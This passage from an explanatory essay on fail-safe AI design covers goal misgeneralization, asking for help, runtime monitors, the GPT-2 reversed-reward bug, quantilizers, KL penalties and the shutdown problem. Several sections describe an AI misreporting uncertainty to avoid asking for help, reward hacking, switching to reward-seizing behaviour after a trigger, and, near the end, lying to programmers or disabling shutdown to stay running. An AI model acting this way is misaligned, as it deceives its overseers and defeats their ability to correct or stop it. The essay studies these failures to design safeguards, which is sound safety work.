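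The effect also depends on how unfamiliar the input looks, which may have little to do with whether the goal still applies. Langosco and colleagues show that changing the contrast of CoinRun's images causes a capability failure, although the whole picture changes without affecting what the agent should do. Moving the coin changes where the agent should go but alters only a few pixels. The agent's skills carry over to these levels because they look almost entirely familiar, so nothing pushes the network towards a constant, cautious output.

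With the bags of coats, the picture might not change at all, and no detector can distinguish two situations that produce the same input. A robot that also detected the removal van outside would have evidence of a difference, but it would still need to treat the van as relevant to its job, which its training would not have taught it to do.

### A guarantee with a mentor

Plaut has also looked for mathematical guarantees. Most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake, so it can safely try everything to see what works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption and uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash.

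Their agent acts for T rounds. In round t it sees an input x_t and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, and the agent never observes it. What matters is the product of the payoffs, the probability of getting through every round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's overall chance and its own:

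R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, agent's action)

The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

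In words, using the mentor's answer for a similar input x′ costs at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this assumption, no algorithm works in every case. If the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor would have avoided it. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and lets the right action differ unpredictably from one section to the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, for example, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent therefore has to guess in roughly 900,000 rounds, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess adds on average only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but after about 450,000 of them, the chance that the agent has avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

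The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. (Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the class can produce.)

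The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor for help in a small, random share of rounds, and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. This keeps the number of mistakes low. The agent also asks for help whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Because of local generalization, this limits how much harm any single mistake can do.

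This algorithm's regret and rate of asking both go to zero, but possibly very slowly. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the rate of asking as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of input dimensions. With one dimension, halving the bound on regret takes 8 times as many rounds. With ten dimensions, it takes about two million times as many, and halving the bound on the rate of asking takes over four trillion times as many. The algorithm may do better than these bounds.

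The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI at all.

Plaut and others later extended the approach to environments that never reset and where the agent's actions affect what happens next. The guarantee is weaker there, because the agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero, whereas in the original setting the total extra risk does.

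The theory's assumption of local generalization runs into the same difficulty as the CoinRun agent. If the distance between inputs is measured on the camera image, a bag of coats is very close to a bag of rubbish, but binning the coats is a serious mistake, so the assumption fails unless L is enormous. It could still hold under a different description of the situation that puts coats and rubbish far apart. The algorithm does not need the description itself, but it does need the correct distances, and Plaut concedes that computing them perfectly is unrealistic. The theorem shows that an agent can become safe and independent if it can recognize what is unfamiliar well enough, but none of the detectors in the CoinRun experiments made that possible.

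### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or slow to respond. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only abstain or follow a policy it has already learned. The reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for following the policy is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The agent sees the policy's reward only if it follows the policy, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

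Liaw and Plaut represent unfamiliarity as the distance from a point where the learned policy works. They assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so at distance d it is at least the reward at the familiar point minus L · d. An agent can therefore limit its possible loss from an experiment by experimenting only near familiar points.

Some caution is provably necessary. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem begin by trying every option once, so they always commit to an option in the first round. If very distant inputs are common enough, the expected loss from that round alone can be infinite.

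Caution also fails in some cases. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, and committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. The agent can find out which only by trying, and it loses LT − 1 points if the bad case is true. If it never tries and the good case is true, it misses out on T points over the whole run. Either way the loss grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round does not shrink as the run gets longer.

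One algorithm draws a trusted region around a familiar point and divides it into small cells. The agent commits inside the region unless it has enough evidence that a cell is harmful, and it abstains everywhere outside. The region is larger when the agent will run for longer. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero. The guarantee gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows, so it is most useful when there are few.

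An agent that stops and asks for help resembles the Westinghouse brake because, in unfamiliar situations, it does nothing by default and needs positive evidence to act. Like the brake, it also needs a safe state that is always available, and not every agent has one.

### Language models that may quit

With language-model agents, researchers can try a version of the same idea that takes much less work, by adding a few sentences to the prompt. Plaut reports a 2025 study by Bonagiri and colleagues, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, which tested 12 language models on 144 tasks that involve using software tools. The tasks come from ToolEmu, a test suite in which another language model rates each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The agents had no obvious expert to ask, so the researchers let them quit instead.

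Each model did every task three times: once with no mention of quitting, once with a sentence saying that it could quit at any time, and once with a longer instruction. The longer instruction required the agent to quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

On average, the longer instruction raised the safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission to quit alone raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01, so most of the benefit came from telling the agents when to quit. The proprietary models (Gemini, Claude and GPT) gained more safety than the open-weight ones, 0.64 on average, though some also lost more helpfulness.

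The result is good for such a small change, but Plaut points out that the study did not test a prompt that told the agents to be careful without mentioning quitting. Perhaps any reminder about safety would have worked as well. The study also used only one set of tasks.

Language models seem to have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each assigned to its chosen answer. For models tuned for chat, this probability was a poor estimate of how often the model was right, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models. This is encouraging for questions with one right answer, but a model can assign high probability to its answers and still pursue the wrong goal.

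### Agents that would not ask

One objection is that an agent with the wrong goal would not ask for help if it expected the answer to interfere with that goal. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. However, he intends asking for help as part of training, not as a way to monitor for misaligned agents after deployment. The aim is to make the agent uncertain about its true objective from the start, so that it has a reason to ask.

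This is a fair reply, but it means the method is not a fail-safe in the engineering sense. Westinghouse's brake works after the hose has burst, whereas Plaut's method is meant to keep the agent from acquiring a fixed wrong goal. If the training fails, the agent may not ask for help.

The objection applies less to the CoinRun agent, whose failure did not involve concealment. A separate rule, based on the agent's outputs or observations, determined when it asked for help, and the agent could not plan around that rule. The rule failed because the signals it used did not reflect that the coin had moved.

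Another problem with training an agent to be careful is that the carefulness also has to generalize. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent to do customer-relations work, each by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but generalizing to new tasks was considerably harder from the safe teacher. They argue that this is partly inherent, because the relationship between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complex than that between a task and any way of doing it. If so, an agent might fail to ask for help on new tasks that it is still capable of doing, which would itself be a kind of goal misgeneralization.

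### Monitors that ignore the goal

Runtime assurance, an approach used in aerospace engineering, does not require the main controller to cooperate. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system. A simpler controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly, performs less well but can keep the system safe. A monitor watches the system's state and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

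For a robot driving towards a wall, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. If the robot moves at speed v and can slow down at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the wall every Δ seconds, it has to hand over when that distance falls to about

v²/2a + v · Δ

If a robot moves at 2 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and is checked ten times a second, the handover comes 2.2 metres from the wall. The monitor works regardless of why the robot is heading there. F-16 fighters carry a similar system. If the aircraft's predicted path hits the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, even if the pilot has passed out.

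The same arrangement also works with a learned controller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a version by Musau and colleagues for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Their switching logic calculates in real time which states the system could soon reach, and lets a safety controller take over if any of those states are unsafe.

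A monitor that can take control away from the main controller meets the third condition of fail-safe design, because the system can reach its safe state without relying on the failed part. It also removes the need for the fourth. The main controller can remain as capable as before. But the monitor needs sound measurements. On the 737 MAX, a monitor that relied on the same broken vane as MCAS would have received the same false readings.

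The agent also needs a simple controller that is safe to switch to. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks for when no normal action is safe. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, then backing up to an earlier state, then planning again, and only then calls a human operator. The paper recommends reporting how often a robot uses each step, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not useful.

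Limits like these are easiest to write down when harm depends on something a sensor can measure, such as distance, speed, temperature, pressure or, in medicine, blood sugar. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied learned controllers for diabetes treatment in a simulator. Controllers that met the safety requirements in training often violated them on new patients. Adding a "shield" that predicted the effect of each action and blocked unsafe ones restored safety. For two strong algorithms, it also increased the time patients spent in the target range by 13 to 14%. The shield's predictions come from learned models, so they could also be wrong for unusual patients. But the safe range for blood sugar is known and doesn't depend on what goal the controller has learned.

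For a software agent, the limits are much harder to specify. *SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a way to certify that an agent may take an action when its memory doesn't establish which of several situations it is in. The method relies on a "safety map" of which actions are safe in which situations, and it can certify an unsafe action if the map is wrong. Somebody therefore still has to know, for example, that sending a particular file to a particular customer would be harmful.

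The robot that throws away the family's winter coats is also difficult to catch this way, because it can do so while staying under its speed limit, keeping its distance from the children and never lifting more than it should. No sensor on the robot measures whether the owner still wants what is in the bag. A cruder limit might still work, such as a rule that every bag has to stand next to the bin for a day before the robot puts it in. The designers could write that rule without having thought of coats, but it would only help if someone in the family walked past the bin and noticed the coats.

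## A reversed reward at OpenAI and limits on how hard a goal is pursued

A speed limit restricts what a system does, whatever its goal. Designers can also limit how hard a system pursues its goal, in the hope that a wrong goal will then do less damage. OpenAI used such a limit in an early experiment with language models. A coding error reversed the model's goal but left the limit working, which made the result worse than if the limit had also failed.

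### Two reversed signs

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. Paid labellers chose the best of four continuations. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores text roughly as the labellers would, and then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that scored higher.

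A model can get high scores without writing coherent English. In one test, the researchers used an automatic sentiment classifier instead of labellers and put no limit on how far the model could change. The model followed each of three different passages with the same string of words, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's average score for this model's output corresponds to text that is 99.97% positive.

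To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. The original model produces y with probability ρ(y|x), and the trained model produces it with probability π(y|x). The weight of the penalty is β. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure, here in nats, of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

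While restructuring their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, and the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty. They do not print the faulty line. Their account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, because reversing r alone would have left the penalty working. The possible combinations are then:

| Reversed sign | What training maximizes | Expected text |
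| --- | --- | --- |
| None | r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent and cheerful |
| The whole reward R | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| The penalty inside R | r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| Both | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent, and of the kind labellers rate lowest |

A plus sign in front of the logarithm rewards the model for straying from the original model, so it earns the most by writing strings that the original would almost never write. When both signs flip, the penalty changes sign twice and works normally again, while r changes sign only once and stays reversed.

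The best possible policy is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β) under the intended objective and to ρ(y|x) · e^(−r/β) with the bug. Suppose β is 0.5 and a continuation scores three standard deviations below average (r = −3 on the researchers' scale). Before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, intended training would make this continuation about 400 times less likely, while the bug makes it about 400 times more likely. Gibberish stays rare in both cases because ρ gives it almost no probability.

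Labellers were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. With the reward reversed, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line, could have prevented this by letting any labeller halt the training. This implies that labellers were reading the model's output during training. If so, they could see the fault but could respond only through their ratings, and the bug made each low rating reinforce the output it was meant to discourage. A cord would have worked because it stops training directly, without relying on the reward.

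This was a coding error, not goal misgeneralization, because the feedback itself was wrong and the model misbehaved without encountering a new situation. This reference classes it as redirected function. The case is useful because it comes close to a controlled comparison of breakdown and redirection. With the same network and labellers, reversing one sign would usually have produced harmless nonsense, but reversing two produced the text that people least wanted. As with the imitation agent's negative scores, the damage depended on a skill the model had kept. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Ziegler and colleagues describe one accidental run and report no run with only one sign reversed.

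The penalty was partly meant to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were reliable. Once the goal was reversed, the penalty kept the offensive text readable. It limited how far the model could move from ordinary writing, but it didn't limit how much harm the model could do while staying that close.

### How much an incomplete goal can cost

Few goals are the exact opposite of what people want, and more often a goal leaves out something they want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such an omission can make outcomes arbitrarily bad.

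In one model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase indefinitely. The human gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score on that goal until it approaches the maximum.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A robot that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and drives the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.

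That loss is limited because negative amounts also use up resources under this formula, so the robot gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. The general theorem instead assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others.

A smaller example shows what can happen then. Suppose the human cares about two attributes, a and b, which can add up to at most 0, and utility is

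U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b)

When a and b are both 0, utility is −2. A robot that maximizes only a has to lower b to do so. When a reaches 3, b is −3 and utility is about −20. When a reaches 10, utility is about −22,000. Utility falls faster as a rises because each further gain in a adds less utility than the one before, while each further loss in b subtracts more.

The theorem has two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, the robot eventually lowers the human's utility to any given level or below, however low that level is and whatever method the robot uses to optimize. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot can maximize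 some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test that guarantees compactness. It requires that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, that each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and that the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Many real goods seem to roughly meet these conditions.

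The theorem allows an "arbitrarily bad" outcome only if an attribute can fall far enough. If b in the small example cannot go below −3, the loss stops at about −20. Any particular world has such lower limits. The rubbish robot cannot throw away more coats than the family owns, though for other systems the lower limit may be somebody's death. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes its proxy as far as possible. It would apply to a learned goal that leaves something out only if the system kept finding ways to pursue that goal further. The CoinRun agent does not, because it has nothing more to gain after it reaches the wall.

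Even a small error in the goal can keep an agent from reaching its real objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to its objective. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for reaching the objective but then spends about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state that gives no reward, so it averages roughly 0.1 points per step. If the designers mistakenly give 5 points per step for being in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the objective's value, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever and never reaching the objective.

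One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the robot to leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy assigns the same value to the attributes it includes as the human does in that situation. They concede that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Alternatively, the human could check the robot at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. Without assumptions about how the robot behaves between checks, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, which gains nothing. This is because the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in its score. The human can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices one attribute only to increase another. The human can then choose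 a proxy from the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and replace it before the robot has moved too far. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their attempts to correct it.

### Quantilizers

These remedies require someone to know which attributes to protect, or to check often enough. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that requires neither. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the need for it with the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. Such a system looks for the most profitable action, which could be one that no ordinary trader would take.

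Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those of human traders. *When to use quantilization* defines it as an agent that ranks these actions by its explicit goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what a trader might do, choosing each action in proportion to how often traders take it.

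The bound on harm takes two lines. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and c(a) ≥ 0 the expected harm it causes, which the goal may ignore entirely. The quantilizer keeps a share q of the probability and scales it up to 1, so it takes no action with probability greater than γ(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) c(a)

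where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm on average.

Suppose a trader's action has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing a crash is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every action that could cause a crash also ranks in the most profitable 1%, so the bound holds even for the worst possible goal.

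| q | Most the risk can grow | Highest risk of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 time | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 |

A quantilizer provides graceful degradation for goals. The worst-case harm from a wrong goal rises in steps that the designers choose in advance, as they let the agent pursue the goal harder. The quantilizer restores the last of the four conditions by limiting what the failed part can do, so it works even if nobody detects that the goal is wrong or knows in what way.

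Choosing the best of n samples gives a similar guarantee. If a system draws 100 actions from the trusted distribution and takes the highest-scoring one, it can do something harmful only if at least one of the 100 was harmful. The risk is therefore at most 100 times that of a single draw.

Quantilization limits performance, because a quantilizer will rarely find a plan much better than anything people would think of. It also still needs people who are safe to imitate. If traders caused a crash once in 200 actions, the bound for q = 0.01 would allow a crash up to half the time. *When to use quantilization* suggests one reason for optimism, which is that designers may forget some possible failures when they write the goal, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

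MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition is a problem for the bound because a risk of one in 10,000 per action could add up to almost 10% over 1,000 actions. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row and the agent quantilizes each one separately, the disaster's probability can grow by a factor of 100 three times, or a million in all. Ranking whole plans and drawing only once avoids this multiplication, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over plans.

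### Limits on average divergence

Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty like the one in the GPT-2 experiment. Both this penalty and a quantilizer keep a system close to trusted behaviour. But a quantilizer limits how much more likely *each* action can become, while KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never moves more than log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution. Suppose developers therefore allow another policy to move 4.6 nats. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster with probability p and the new policy does so with probability α, the divergence has to be at least

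α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − p)]

If p is one in a million, α can reach about 38% before this exceeds 4.6 nats. The quantilizer would cause the disaster at most 0.01% of the time.

A penalty also doesn't cap how much the probability of a single action can change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) rederives the optimum as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward. The tilt multiplies an action's probability by e^(R/β) before rescaling, so an action with a large enough mistaken reward can become likely no matter how rare it was under the base policy.

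*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. It splits the proxy reward U into true utility V and an error X. If U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

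The construction raises the probability of extremely high rewards by a small amount. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ tries. A policy that raises this to once in 100,000 tries gains at least 10 points of average reward from those cases alone. Such rewards are now ten trillion times as likely but still rare, so the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

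If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is about as useful as the base model, despite its enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic because the optimization achieves nothing, but their theorem does not show that the policy is worse than the base model. However, if harm is heavy-tailed, as market losses can be, the same construction applies to harm, and a policy very close to the base model could do great harm.

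The reward models they tested do not seem to have this problem. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer texts with extreme scores.

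If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper bound, weakening the penalty makes true utility rise without limit. Earlier research had found that optimizing reward models too hard makes results worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and utility are not independent. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it causes problems when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to take huge losses into account.

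One of their theorems also covers an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and have much heavier tails than true utility, the actions it picks become, on average, no better than the base policy's as the threshold rises. A very small q can therefore weaken the protection without making the agent more useful.

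### A trusted policy and a model of it

A quantilizer's bound depends on the trusted distribution being safe. Designers rarely have that distribution, so they use a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the model and the distribution can undo the bound's protection.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but their imitator assigns it a small probability. An agent identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues work out how often an imitator would give real probability to something terrible, in the case of an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and favours shorter ones.

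For any simple event that has never happened before, the data fit at least two explanations of how people behave. One is that they behave as they have so far. Another is that they do so only until the event, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. The data can't rule out the second explanation, because the event hasn't happened yet. It is less likely only because it takes longer to write down. If the extra clause took 10 bits, the imitator would have to give this explanation about a thousandth of the weight of the first. An agent could then wait for the event and switch to maximizing reward, for a penalty of about 10 bits, or 7 nats.

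More training data makes little difference. It rules out some of the simple events that could serve as a trigger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly.

The paper analyses KL limits, but quantilizers have the same problem. If the imitator gives a disastrous action a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can take that action with a probability of up to one in ten. The bound still holds, but it is based on the imitator's risk, and the people being imitated may never have taken the action at all.

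Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The experiment limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens (short pieces of text). With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first silences used up much of the 20 nats, but once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

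With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing part of the time. Ten nats roughly corresponds to making something 22,000 times as likely, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student like this. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

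A silent teacher is a mild failure. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, since the theory is about an imitator that nobody can build, and silence is not the kind of reward-seizing plan it describes. But the experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to a simple pattern with a small amount of divergence and then continue the pattern with almost no more. Developers should therefore look at the total divergence over an episode and not just the average per token.

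Cohen and colleagues' solution is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the *lowest* probability assigned by any explanation that still has substantial weight. If one of those explanations gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a human for help. With high probability, this imitator never rates an action as likelier than the real people would, so limiting how far the agent diverges from the imitator also limits how far it diverges from the people. The same inequality would repair the quantilizer's bound, as long as the agent asks for help instead of scaling the probabilities back up to 1.

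The imitator asks less often over time, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, though they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### A wrong goal inside the policy

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit an optimizer that pursues an explicit score. In goal misgeneralization, the score used in training is correct. Limiting how hard training optimized for the coin would not have taught the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand wall. After training, the agent's network turns each screen directly into a move without using a score. The wrong goal is part of that mapping, so there is no separate search to restrict.

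One reply is to limit the finished policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent hands over permanently to an existing "prior" policy before its expected harm can exceed a limit d. At each step, the method adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the prior took over next, and the agent may continue only while the total is below d. For example, if d is 1, the harm so far is 0.6 and handing over would add at most 0.3, the total is 0.9 and the agent may continue. As with the Simplex architecture, the protection does not depend on the agent's goal, but it requires a measure of harm, a prior policy that is safe enough, and a model of the environment whose margin of error includes the environment's true behavior.

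Developers can also train a policy specifically against bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tests a training method called RePULSe, which made bad outputs rarer than a comparison method did at a similar average reward. With a KL penalty, though, a model trained close to its optimum must give up some average reward to make bad outputs rarer still. These results are experimental and carry no guarantee like the quantilizer's, and the method depends on being able to recognize bad outputs.

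A quantilizer needs no measure of harm, and designers could apply one to a policy they do not trust. A separate source would propose 100 actions, and the learned policy would choose one. Whatever goal the policy had learned, the risk would be at most 100 times the risk of taking a single proposal from that source. This answers the objection that the goal is in the wrong place, but only if the proposals are safe in the new situation.

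The rubbish robot's designers might train an imitator on recordings of rubbish being taken out in the original homes, where people carry every black bag by the back door to the bin. In the house of the family that is moving, the imitator would probably propose the same thing nearly every time. The risk of a single proposal would then be close to 1, so a limit of 100 times that risk would give no protection. Recordings of removal workers would be better, since the workers are likely to ask what is in a bag before they throw it away.

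## The off switch as a safe state

If the limits on an agent's behaviour fail, someone can still try to switch the agent off. Shutdown is like stopping a train in that a stopped program does no further harm, provided it wasn't halfway through something important. However, an off switch does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas a train's brakes engage automatically if the brake pipe breaks.

### Safeguards that act on a loss

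The air brake comes on when the pipe loses pressure, and the dead-man's handle applies the same idea to the driver. On many trains the driver must keep a handle or pedal pressed down. If he collapses and releases it, the power cuts out and the brakes come on, even if nobody has noticed he is ill.

With an ordinary off switch, the machine keeps running unless a person notices that something is wrong, decides that it is serious and presses the switch in time. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had working cutout switches but used them late. An off switch only lets people respond to a fault they have already noticed, so it does not meet the first condition of fail-safe design, that the fault shows itself.

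Designers can make an off switch more like a dead-man's handle by requiring the system to have its permission renewed to keep running. For example, an agent's login credentials could expire every 15 minutes unless a supervisor renews them. If the supervisor falls asleep or the connection fails, the agent loses access to its tools. Many computers contain a similar device, a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless its program keeps sending a signal. The timer can detect a frozen program, but it misses one that is running smoothly towards the wrong goal, because that program keeps sending the signal.

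Even a railway dead-man's pedal can fail to stop a train when the driver is incapacitated. Near Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, a train driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve, killing him and six other people.

Renewing an agent's permission can become just as automatic. A supervisor with 100 agents, each needing renewal every 15 minutes, would have to make a decision every nine seconds and would soon approve everything by reflex. More time would not necessarily prevent mistakes. The rubbish robot's supervisor would probably renew its permission after a morning of successful deliveries to the bin. Expiring permission therefore protects against a supervisor's absence, but it does not stop a supervisor from renewing permission by mistake.

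Access that expires unless a supervisor renews it has the advantage that the agent cannot keep it just by ignoring a message. But the agent might be able to persuade the supervisor to renew it, so it also matters whether the agent would have any reason to.

### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. The paper points out that a simple agent is easy to stop with a button, but a more capable one may consider disabling the shutdown code, talking people out of pressing the button, or building other agents that have no button. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

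The shutdown problem is to find a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes and whose average the agent maximizes, that makes the agent behave as follows:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent the press.
- It does not try to cause the press.
- It makes sure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

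One obvious solution is to award a fixed number of points for shutting down after a press. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its ordinary work and a 50% chance that someone will press the button. It can spend 1 point's worth of effort to lower that chance to 10%, perhaps by lying to its programmers, or to raise it to 90%, perhaps by alarming them. The cost applies only if it goes on working. Its expected scores are then:

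| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 | **8.7** | 6.3 |
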